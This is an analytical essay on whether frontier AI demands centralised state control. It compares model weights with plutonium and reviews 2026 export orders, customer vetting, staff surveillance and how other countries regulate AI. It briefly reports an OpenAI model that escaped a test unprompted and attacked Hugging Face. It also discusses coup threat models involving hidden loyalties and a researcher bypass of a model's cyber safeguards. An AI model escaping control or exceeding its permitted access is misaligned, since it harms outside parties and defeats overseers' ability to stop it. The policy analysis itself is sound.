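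Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is a strict claim about external politics, but it depends on somebody drawing a "black ball", a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. A comment on the forum post *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* quotes his view that the reason for comprehensive surveillance is roughly as strong as the hypothesis is probable. The economist Robin Hanson was more sceptical in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (2018), doubting that technology is making such scenarios more likely and warning against relying too much on governance.

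Frontier AI fits only part of Bostrom's example. A model can provide instructions for making a pathogen but not the materials, and Bostrom himself suggests a milder measure for that case: a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needs a synthesis machine. Monitoring those companies would provide much of the protection that monitoring every model user would. A cyberattack is harder to stop this way, because the attacker needs only a computer and an internet connection.

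If Bostrom's reasoning is right, it supports worldwide policing, which neither democracies nor dictatorships have achieved. It does not favour dictatorship in any one country, because if a single attacker anywhere can start a pandemic, a country that puts a surveillance tag on all its own citizens still depends on every other country to police theirs.

### A state project or a watched industry

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published a series of essays called *Situational Awareness* in 2024. According to Winter and Bullock's summary in *Radical Optionality* (2026), he predicted that the US government would, for national security reasons, ban private companies from working on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. It would then spend trillions of dollars on its own "AGI Manhattan Project", starting in perhaps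 2027 or 2028. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at nearly all intellectual tasks.) He considered this course necessary and "inevitable".

If officials believe that only a state project can keep AI safe, they may start one even if they are wrong, much as countries may copy a security law written for another country's plutonium. Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock doubt Leopold Aschenbrenner's dates and his certainty about who will develop transformative AI. The years he named haven't arrived, so his forecast can't yet be judged.

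*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) also starts from national security but rejects a state monopoly. It expects fear to restrain states. As Delaney restates the argument in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival alone develops superintelligence, a system better than people in every strategically important field. They would therefore launch cyberattacks on the rival's data centres, or even bomb its computing and energy plants. On this view, a Manhattan Project that everyone can see would invite the attack it was meant to prevent.

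Hendrycks and his co-authors want central control of the inputs to AI. They would have governments track AI chips as they track enriched uranium, keep dangerous capabilities from "rogue actors", and make more chips at home, since a crisis over Taiwan could cut off the supply. Private companies would still build the models. This resembles the American nuclear industry, where many companies operate under a single regulator. If their plan would work, a state project isn't necessary, even for people who share Aschenbrenner's fears.

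### Control that nobody needs but somebody gets

Other writers think that AI suits centralised power without requiring it. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Justin Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, who hold that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are about equally strong. Outside it, a country has either a "despotic Leviathan", a state that crushes society, or an "absent Leviathan", a state too weak to protect anyone's rights. Bullock and his colleagues think AGI could push a country out on either side, by giving the state far better surveillance or by giving private groups abilities that the state can't match.

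One of their mechanisms is the falling cost of enforcement. In 2022 the American road safety regulator made Tesla recall software that rolled slowly through empty junctions, as human drivers often do. Police officers had always been able to use their judgment in enforcing the rule against rolling stops. Once software made every stop visible, the regulator enforced the rule completely. When Ayres worried about wiretaps and informers, people had to listen to the tapes, which limited how much a government could watch. AI removes much of that limit.

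Bullock and colleagues also expect AI agents to replace many officials. If people can control these systems but nobody deliberately builds in ways for others to share that control, they write, the "natural consequence" is that very few people make the decisions. This is a conditional form of Winner's weaker version. It is mostly theory so far, and their own evidence suggests that governments are slow to act on AI's output. In one trial, a model identified fake companies for a tax department, and inspectors confirmed that they didn't exist. The department then acted late and inconsistently because it had no procedure for following up.

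*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) raises a deeper concern. It argues that states serve their people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The need for an educated workforce and a motivated army encouraged governments to provide schools and extend political rights. Mitchell made a similar argument about coal miners, whose strikes could stop a country. If AI did the work and the fighting, citizens would lose this leverage, whoever owned the AI.

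Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar apply the same thought to the seizure of power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who attempts a coup needs many people to cooperate, and any of them may refuse. AI systems could replace these people and obey one leader. Developers could also build secret loyalties into a model, or a small group could have sole access to capabilities that nobody else can match. The researchers propose rules against AI systems that help with coups, checks for hidden loyalties, and wider sharing of access to the strongest systems. These dangers are a reason against central control, because all three are greatest in a closed project under one authority.

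In the 2026 essay *Locked Down*, the AI policy writer Leicht expects the US government to take control of frontier AI by default. He writes that the printing press spread because no political authority was strong enough to stop it, and that governments failed to contain encryption because the technology was too elusive. AI, by contrast, depends on large data centres, heavy investment and official goodwill. He also thinks control could last, because a government could use the best AI to monitor chips and the developers who might catch up.

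In Leicht's account, each step responds to a real danger. A government worries that a model will be stolen, misused or freely published, and adds a restriction, such as the export controls of June 2026 that took Anthropic's Fable 5 off the market. The restriction later softens but seldom disappears. The post *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* makes the legal side of this forecast more plausible by arguing that existing American laws already allow a government takeover on grounds of national security. British nuclear policing followed Leicht's pattern, growing even as the country gave up on plutonium fuel.

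Leicht nevertheless sees a choice about who holds the new powers. He wants civilian agencies to share them with the intelligence services, Congress to pass a law soon, and independent evaluators to test models. He argues that if the evaluators are better at testing than the National Security Agency, officials will find it harder to justify doing the work in secret. He admits that none of this would stop a determined government. He therefore forecasts heavy control but denies that it must sit in one place, and that denial counts against any strict version of the thesis.

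### The case for resilience

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations have to rebuild their work around it. They oppose restricting powerful models to a few organisations, because enforcement would have to become more intrusive as training gets cheaper, and because society would come to depend on a few companies whose failure would expose everyone.

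They prefer resilience, or strengthening the many places where an attack could do harm. An email filter, for example, can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it. If they are right, resilience can serve the same purpose as central control. It works best against frequent attacks that each do limited damage, because defenders can learn from the ones that succeed. It is less suited to an engineered pandemic, where one failure may be too many. Hospitals and factories also adopt AI slowly because they have to reorganise to use it, but an attacker doesn't face that delay.

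In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that governments should cooperate on superintelligence instead of racing to build it. A government would race only if it expected a decisive military advantage. But a system that powerful would give rivals a reason to attack first, might escape its builders' control, and would give whoever ran it enormous power over their own country. These dangers grow with the advantage that motivates the race. A cooperation agreement would need inspectors with access to data centres, so it would replace a national monopoly with international oversight.

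Winter and Bullock describe a related proposal by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He wants people to speed up technologies that favour defence, so that nobody has to develop AI in a closed, secret and centralised project. Winter and Bullock would avoid heavy rules for now and spend generously on the government's ability to make good ones later. They think building this ability takes years and bad rules are hard to undo.

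They draw two lessons from nuclear technology. In their view, excessive regulation of nuclear power led to many deaths because people went on breathing smoke from other fuels. Yet nobody would let private citizens buy nuclear weapons. The choice of comparison matters because AI would need ordinary rules if it were like electricity, but a guarded monopoly if it were like a bomb. Plutonium is a more useful comparison than either because it is both a fuel and a bomb material.

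### Model weights and plutonium

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone who copies them has the model. Critics in the 1970s feared that plutonium would become widespread, and people who want to guard AI often raise the same concern about weights. The comparison holds for only some properties.

| Property of frontier AI | Stage | Plutonium | Effect on the case for central control |
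|---|---|---|---|
| Training the strongest models needs rare chips | Training | Needs a reactor and a reprocessing plant | Strengthens it, since there are few sites to watch |
| A thief can copy weights and leave the original | Storage | Theft leaves a shortage | Strengthens the case for guards, weakens the case for searches afterwards |
| Weights give off no radiation | Storage | Radiation is weak and easy to shield | Weakens the case for searches |
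| Weights run wherever there are enough chips | Use | A thief still has to build a bomb | Strengthens the case for preventing theft, but makes control of use harder |
| The uses are general | Use | Fuel and weapons | Weakens it, because a lock-up costs far more |
| A model can act by itself | All three | Inert | Strengthens the case for authority inside the organisation, but not for a single controller |

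Scarce chips give governments a place to apply control without watching the public. They can count large data centres much as they count reprocessing plants. But this control weakens over time. According to Bullock and colleagues, the computing that a language model needs to reach a given level of performance has halved about every eight months since 2012. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10,000 chips to train today. After five years, or 7.5 halvings, it would take:

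10,000 / 2^7.5 ≈ 55 chips

A small company can own 55 chips. Most of the methods that Bullock and colleagues discuss for improving a finished model, such as giving it better tools or prompts, helped as much as using five times the training computation would have, often for less than 1 percent of the original training cost. So tracking chips can show who is building the strongest models, but it can't keep any particular ability scarce for long.

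Plutonium accounts were too imprecise to reveal a slow theft, but when a thief copies a model's weights, nothing goes missing. A model with a trillion parameters, each taking one byte, fills a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection that carries a billion bits a second would copy it in 8,000 seconds, a little over two hours. If the company limited the server's outgoing traffic to a million bits a second, the copy would take 93 days. Like a thicker vault door, such a limit makes theft harder without anyone having to investigate employees' friends. It wouldn't stop someone who could walk out with the drive, so the company would still need some vetting and physical security.

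Model weights give off no radiation, but this matters less than it seems because well-wrapped plutonium was already hard to detect. A bigger difference is that finding one stolen copy of a file doesn't recover the others, which may be in another country. Searches, curfews and detentions would therefore achieve very little. That weakens the half of Ayres's argument about emergencies and makes prevention more important, including the clearances and monitoring that worried Shattuck.

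A thief would still need chips to run the model, which limits the damage at first. The hypothetical one-terabyte file would need at least eight chips with 140 gigabytes of memory each. These fit in one server, but large-scale attacks would need many servers. Leicht expects freely published models to bring today's frontier risks to consumer hardware eventually. The necessary chips would then be as common as the glass and metal in Bostrom's story, and a government that wanted to control use would have to monitor ordinary computers. AI could then threaten liberty more than plutonium ever did, unless resilience worked well enough to make this surveillance unnecessary.

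AI's general use makes this choice harder. In 1977 officials expected at most 20,000 plutonium workers to need clearances, but hundreds of millions of people use AI models. Harmful requests are also difficult to tell from useful ones, because an engineer repairing a program and a criminal attacking it may both ask a model to find the program's flaws. The United States escaped the plutonium dilemma by doing without a fuel that would have saved less than half a percent of its energy bill. A country that expects AI to transform its economy will find AI harder to do without.

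Unlike plutonium, an AI model may escape without anyone's help. Leicht reports that an OpenAI model, without instruction, broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Vetting the staff or putting a general in charge of them doesn't address this danger. Whoever runs such a model needs someone who can stop it at once, like the captain of Engels's ship in a storm. A company, a public agency or an elected committee could give a person that power.

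A single state project would leave fewer places from which a model could escape. If five companies each had a 1 percent chance of an escape in a year, and their chances were independent, the chance of at least one would be:

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 percent

One project would do better on this measure as long as its own chance stayed below 4.9 percent. But it would have fewer outsiders to catch its mistakes. The two-person rule for nuclear weapons works because two people seldom go wrong in the same way at the same time, while two copies of one model may well do so. Anyone planning the kind of coup that Davidson and his co-authors describe would also have only one project to capture.

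## What has securing frontier AI required so far?

In the United States, private companies build the strongest AI models and guard the weights themselves, and there is no single state project for frontier AI. How much protection the weights need depends on who is trying to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

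| Level | Attacker the company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Skilled individuals looking for an easy target |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

RAND's researchers advised companies to keep model weights on a few well-guarded systems, give fewer people access and prepare for disloyal insiders. They thought the highest level of security would need help from national security agencies. These measures apply to a company's own equipment and employees, and don't require it to watch anyone outside.

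In 2025 Anthropic said that its new protections were aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers who don't work for governments, which is roughly RAND's level 3. OpenAI says that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and nation-states, according to a Reuters report in The Indian Express. Those threats cover levels 3 to 5, but the investment doesn't show that OpenAI can stop them.

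Much smaller attackers have already got into both companies. In July 2026, three researchers at a security firm used an Anthropic model to break into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached the repository that holds most of the company's code. In October, a startup said it had reached Anthropic's internal chat channels, where staff discussed sensitive details of models. OpenAI says the repository doesn't contain weights, so neither case shows that anyone could have copied a model, but both suggest that the companies guarded their other secrets less well.

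In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says it is "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights. This is hard to confirm or refute because copying a file leaves the original in place.

### The order of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Fable 5, for the public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched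 off both versions for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account, in which the researchers got the model to find some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested eight other models, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

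If the first account is right, Anthropic had in effect released Mythos 5 to the public, and officials had good reason to act within days. If Anthropic is right, the order took away nothing attackers couldn't get elsewhere. The government did not publish the order or its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports another possible motive, concern that a China-linked group might use the bypass, but relies on anonymous sources for this.

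The legal objections concern the order's breadth and secrecy. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely legal basis for the order. The Act lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department has often sent such letters about chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never one that covered every foreigner. In February the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, so some people suspected that the government was singling it out.

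Just Security also notes that Commerce may have had no other tool, because the administration had avoided broader rules for AI. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants this done under a statute with a transparent and fair process. It said applying the June standard to every company would essentially halt new releases.

On 26 June the department let a small group of cyber defenders use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls. Fable 5 returned the next day, after 19 days offline. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, work with the government on protocols for future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the department could reimpose the controls.

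Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also blocks a larger number of harmless coding requests. This technical fix did what the ban on foreigners was meant to do. The order may have made Anthropic work faster, and officials can fairly say that the delay made the model safer. But nationality was a poor test of danger, because an American criminal could use the bypass as easily as a foreign one. Officials probably barred foreigners because export law gave them power over foreigners.

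Ayres expected the government to investigate plutonium workers individually. The June order excluded employees by citizenship, without investigating them or letting them prove their loyalty. It also affected customers and, through the shutdown, hundreds of millions of people. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need to check users' nationality. If companies add these checks, people may have to show identity papers to use ordinary software.

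### Why filters lead to watching customers

Anthropic had already begun keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get round the safeguards. Suppose that each attempt has a 1 percent chance of succeeding and that the attempts are independent. After 100 attempts, the chance that at least one has worked is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent

Real attempts to get past a filter aren't independent, because a filter that detects a trick once will usually detect it again. But even with a very good filter, a company still wants to know who keeps trying.

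This is the closest parallel so far to the wiretaps Ayres feared. It covers far more people than any wiretap, though customers know about it and can use another company's model. Some monitoring seems necessary while filters are imperfect, but how long to keep the data and who may read it are choices. The government's role makes those choices more important. Anthropic has promised to tell officials about significant misuse and to give them its threat reports before publication.

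### Approving customers one by one

Two weeks after the Anthropic order, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to give GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information.

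OpenAI's public description was gentler. It said it had told the government which partners were taking part, and that such a process should not become the "long-term default". *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI sent names to officials, who gave feedback. The company called the arrangement voluntary, but it could not easily refuse, because the Commerce Department had just forced its main rival's best models offline and Lutnick discussed GPT-5.6 with Altman two days before the launch.

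Axios's source defended the request, saying that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability and that officials wanted to be sure of its safeguards. The president had signed an order on 2 June for a voluntary scheme in which companies would give the government up to 30 days' early access to powerful models. The scheme didn't exist yet, so officials improvised. By OpenAI's own standard, the model did not reach the most dangerous level because in tests on two web browsers it found the beginnings of an attack but never produced a working one.

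Critics objected to the process more than to the delay. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton business school described the government's use of existing powers as "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, said the system had no consistent rules or firm limits on state power. Without published criteria or a right of appeal, officials can shut a company they dislike out of its market.

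The approvals lasted 13 days. On 9 July OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to the public after what it called a green light from the government, Fortune (2026) reported. Officials could hardly have kept vetting customers for long. If a model had 100 million users and each check took one hour, the work would take:

100,000,000 hours / 2,000 hours a year = 50,000 officials for a year

Approving users by name can therefore work only for a brief preview or a small group of specialists. Ayres had no need to predict it, because the buyers of plutonium fuel would have been a few licensed electricity companies. Allowing time to test the model was a reasonable security measure. But OpenAI could have chosen the first users itself, as Anthropic had done in April with an earlier version of Mythos, so requiring the government to approve each one was a political choice.

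### "Digital nuclear weapons" and unpublished rules

On 30 June John Ratcliffe, the director of the CIA, said it was not misplaced to describe the capabilities of frontier models as "akin to digital nuclear weapons". The Straits Times' *CIA boss compares cutting-edge AI to nuclear weapons* presented this as a tacit defence of the recent restrictions. The same day, the Commerce Department cleared Fable 5 for public release again, with improved safeguards. Governments do not allow the public to buy nuclear weapons, however good the safeguards, so officials were not treating the comparison as literally true.

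They did borrow one nuclear habit, secrecy. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that the administration and the companies were working on secret safety measures, and that lawmakers were attacking the administration's "ad-hoc" strategy. By then the federal centre that tests AI models had stopped publishing its reports. In November, two former officials said its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (Associated Press, *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). The centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some observers thought being closer to the president might bring it more money, while others feared officials would soften its findings to please the industry.

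Some of this secrecy is easy to justify, because publishing a working bypass would help attackers. But a report on a model's safety can usually leave out such details. Without these reports, voters and members of Congress can't tell whether the government restricted a model because it was dangerous.

Atomic secrecy was much broader, but it was based on a published statute, and *The Progressive* could challenge it in court. An unpublished letter or an informal reporting line gives outsiders little to challenge. Ayres expected courts and legislatures to give up their checks on the executive gradually as the danger grew. In June they had hardly any checks to give up, because Congress had passed no law for the situation and Anthropic settled its dispute by negotiation.

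### Spies and staff

The espionage cases are the best argument for vetting employees. In January 2026 a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. In October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and permanent US resident. Prosecutors accuse him of hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. They also say he used an internal AI tool to find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers, and was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him. OpenAI fired him. No court had ruled on these accusations when they became public.

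If the charges are true, Alfozan was after conversations. Better protection for weights would not have stopped him, which is one reason companies now watch people and rooms as well as servers. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarises a *Financial Times* investigation of these measures:

- OpenAI has hired from the CIA, put up turnstiles and "tented spaces", and separated its public meeting rooms from its private ones.
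- Meta keeps its most advanced AI group in a building that other staff can't enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.
- Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. It says that it vets personnel strictly, limits access and monitors for insider risk.

Anthropic warned investors in a stock market filing that people had applied for jobs there under false identities, and that hostile states might pressure employees after they joined. Checking applicants' identities and watching for unusual downloads are sensible responses to those dangers.

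This part of Ayres's forecast has come closest to happening, but private companies are doing most of it. The AI companies' public descriptions cover identity, access and insider risk, and mention nothing like Kerr-McGee's questions about affairs and union membership. If that changes, employees have less protection, because monitoring that exposes a spy can also expose a colleague who is warning a reporter about safety. An expert panel convened by California's governor recommended in November that the state extend its protection of AI whistleblowers to contractors and former employees.

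Others want to focus on foreigners. After Alfozan's arrest, Amy Kremer, who chairs the campaign group Humans First, warned that weak federal oversight and foreign nationals working at AI companies could endanger national security, according to Mint. Both convicted and accused engineers were said to be helping foreign states, so the concern has some basis. But if a company had 2,000 foreign employees and two were spies, removing every foreigner would also remove 1,998 loyal people, and would miss any American whom a foreign service had paid or threatened.

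Limiting what each person can see would do more. If a company divides its work into 50 projects and gives each employee access to one, a spy of any nationality can read only about a fiftieth of it. For years, anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects unrelated to their job, and employees complained to the leadership about it. The company has since restricted access to sensitive work, and in August it moved a quarter of its production engineers to security. Dividing the work makes research slower and less open, which helps explain the delay. Will DePue, who resigned from OpenAI in April, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

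The Nvidia scandal shows another weakness in screening by origin or rank. In October *The New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials considered Alice Huang, a former executive at a major Nvidia customer, to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November. The board reinstated him 11 days later, after President Trump lobbied its members, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Nvidia says that his dealings with her were not unusual and involved no trade secrets. Checks on engineers would not have covered him, and the president's intervention suggests that politics affects who faces scrutiny.

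### The measures beside Ayres's list

| Measure in 2026 | Nearest thing Ayres foresaw | Whom it affects | Did security require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetting and monitoring of staff | Investigation of plutonium workers' character and associations | Employees | Yes in some form, since insiders have stolen secrets; how far it goes is a choice |
| Closed work areas and divided access | Plants built side by side, which he suggested as a milder alternative | Employees | Yes, and it restricts liberty very little |
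| Ban on foreign nationals | Loyalty checks, but without an investigation | Employees and customers, then the public through the shutdown | No; a better filter dealt with the reported bypass |
| Approval of customers by name | None | Customers | A delay for testing was defensible; approving each customer was a political choice |
| Keeping users' data for 30 days | Wiretaps and informers | Customers | Partly, while filters can fail |
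| Unpublished orders and test results | Weaker checks by courts and legislatures | The public | Only for details that would help an attacker |

None of these measures resembles the neighbourhood searches, detentions or military trials that Ayres expected after the theft of a bomb, but no comparable AI emergency has occurred. The pressure he predicted also reversed within a few weeks. Officials imposed severe controls in June and had removed most of them by 9 July, perhaps partly because American companies were losing business to foreign rivals. Nobody earned much by trading plutonium in the 1970s, so Ayres had less reason to expect an industry strong enough to resist controls.

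### From improvised orders to written rules

In November several groups proposed replacing these improvised arrangements with rules. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) is modeled on nuclear regulation. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a scale of hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with required safeguards for each level. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as they do in large banks and nuclear power plants, with full access to models and buildings. Companies that knowingly hid serious risks in AI built for the military could face penalties.

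This answers the main legal complaint about June, because a company would know the rules before it released a model. It also puts the burden on companies. The examiners would check whether safeguards prevent theft and misuse, and would stay out of content moderation and business decisions. But nobody has written the safeguards for each level yet, and they could include government clearances for staff or identity checks for users. The framework doesn't call for the kind of civil liberties assessment Ayres wanted for plutonium.

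Anthropic's draft bill would make it much harder to repeat the June order. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could try to stop a model, and it would have to convince a federal judge that there was a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escaped model. The bypass Anthropic described in June would fall far short of that threshold. Anthropic clearly has an interest in setting the threshold high, but a judge would at least make the government produce its evidence.

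California's panel preferred a faster approach. It recommended letting state officials order an immediate shutdown when a company refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026). Companies would have 48 hours to report a critical incident instead of 15 days, and would have to show that they can switch their models off. An immediate shutdown suits a case where an agent has broken out of a test and is attacking other computers, since the agent could do great damage before a hearing began. A dispute over a flaw in a model's safeguards usually leaves time for a judge.

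At the start of December these were all still proposals. Democrats had won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections, and members of both parties had formed a caucus on AI safety. Wiblin thinks an AI bill could get the 60 votes it needs in the Senate, but doubts that a strong one could get the 67 needed to override a presidential veto. In September a single senator, Rand Paul, had blocked a bill that would have made AI companies install a kill switch. The department could reimpose the June controls on Anthropic without any of these bills, a power Lutnick had reserved in his letter.

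## Do democracies and autocracies control frontier AI in the same way?

American officials controlled frontier AI in 2026 mainly through export law and private negotiation. Other governments face the same technology, so comparing their responses with the American one can show how much of it came from AI and how much from American politics. China is a one-party state with its own leading developers, while the European Union and Britain are democracies that depend mostly on American developers.

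### China steers its companies

Private companies build most of the strongest models in China, as they do in the United States. Under rules from 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register its model with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, before offering a chatbot to the public. A technical standard from 2024 requires the company to write test questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it should not answer. The standard's list of risks begins with content that violates "core socialist values", such as calls to overthrow the government. The test hardly covers help with weapons or hacking.

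The Chinese government also now requires some founders, researchers and executives at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get official approval before travelling abroad, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Beijing had long restricted travel by nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, but rarely by people at private companies. Officials decide whom to restrict by their importance to the country, whatever their rank. In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed permission, even for short trips, according to the Ukrainian site InternetUA. These reports rely on anonymous sources, and nobody outside the government knows how many people the limits cover.

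That month China also introduced exit bans for citizens whom officials consider a danger to industrial or technological security, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). China's rules restrict its own experts' travel abroad, whereas Washington's June order blocked foreigners' access to a model. Ayres's list of measures for plutonium workers did not include a requirement to get permission for personal travel.

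Beijing has not needed to take over China's AI companies. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* calls its approach "state steering". Officials can allocate computing power, buy services, set standards and press state-owned firms to build data centres and form partnerships. Seizing a company could drive away the researchers who made it valuable. Segal writes more bluntly in *The AI Balance of Power* that there is little question the Communist Party is in command. The two accounts are compatible if the Party sets the goals and the companies choose how to meet them.

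American AI companies may even work more closely with their country's security services than Chinese companies do. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency, and finds no evidence that Chinese AI companies are deeply involved in military work. That lack of evidence is weak support, because the Chinese press cannot investigate the army, but the American example at least shows that close ties between AI companies and intelligence agencies don't require a dictatorship.

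Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also let anyone download the weights of strong models, while American companies guard theirs. A shortage of chips is probably one reason. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing performance in AI clusters and China 15 percent, according to Segal, and a company with few chips can still win foreign users by letting them run its models on their own machines. The director of the CIA compared frontier models to nuclear weapons, yet China's authoritarian government has so far allowed its companies to publish theirs, though it may stop as the models become more dangerous.

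### Europe can withdraw a model, and Britain can ask to test one

Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ calculations a second, would reach that number in:

10²⁵ / (10⁴ × 10¹⁵) = 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days

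The developer must then notify the Commission, test the model for dangerous abilities, report serious incidents and protect the weights. The Commission can demand documents, examine the model and, if necessary, restrict or withdraw it from the European market. It can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies can appeal to the EU's courts.

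The Act is less strict than a licensing system because a developer doesn't need permission before it releases a model. It also doesn't cover military or national security uses. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so it is too early to tell how firmly it will use them.

Britain relies on its AI Security Institute, a government body that opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, to test leading models for abilities such as hacking and helping with biological weapons. It tests some models before release. The Institute has no legal power to demand access to a model or stop its release, so it can test only by agreement with companies that think the tests are worthwhile.

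| Government | Outside check on the model | Can it stop a release? | Older practice it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Registration before public launch, mostly for political content | Yes | Censorship |
| European Union | Legal duties, with inspection by the Commission | It can withdraw a model, subject to appeal | Product safety law |
| Britain | Voluntary tests by a public institute | No specific power | Government research |
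| United States | Voluntary tests and improvised orders | It did so in June 2026 | Export controls |

### Need, imitation or rivalry?

All four governments let private companies build frontier models and want somebody outside the company to examine them. The similarity is loose, because a Chinese official checks for dissent while a British scientist checks for hacking skills. Each government adapted a tool it already had, much as the French state planned railways while the British Parliament waited for promoters to propose them.

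Practical need explains the British and European tests fairly well, since they look for dangers the models might really pose. It explains China's registration rules poorly, because the Party censored newspapers and websites long before it had chatbots to regulate. Some of the resemblance between countries' controls probably also comes from governments copying one another. The United States set up its own testing institute soon after Britain announced one, and other governments followed.

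Rivalry best explains the harshest measures. The June order and the Chinese travel limits both aim to keep knowledge from a foreign competitor, and neither Britain nor the EU, which are not competing to lead in AI, has done anything similar. The Cairo Review adds that each side takes the other's controls as proof of a military project. Chinese analysts drew that conclusion when the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use, and many Americans regard Chinese AI companies as effectively state property.

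The article lists a Chinese breakthrough among the events that might lead Washington to take over its AI companies. Beijing might take over its own if American companies crossed a dangerous threshold while China still depended on private firms with other priorities. So if one government took over its companies, the other might do the same out of fear. Takeovers in both countries would then look like evidence that frontier AI requires state control, when one government had only reacted to the other.

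### How long a locked model stays ahead

Strict control of the best models achieves less if equally good ones soon become free to download. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The estimate predates the models of 2026. It also measures general ability, so the gap for a particular skill, such as finding software flaws, could be longer or shorter.

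If the estimate still holds, a dangerous ability that appears in a closed model will appear in an open one about three months later, and nobody can recall an open model once thousands of people have copied it. Restricting access to the closed model would therefore give defenders about three months to repair their software, which is a good reason for a short delay but a weak one for a permanent state monopoly.

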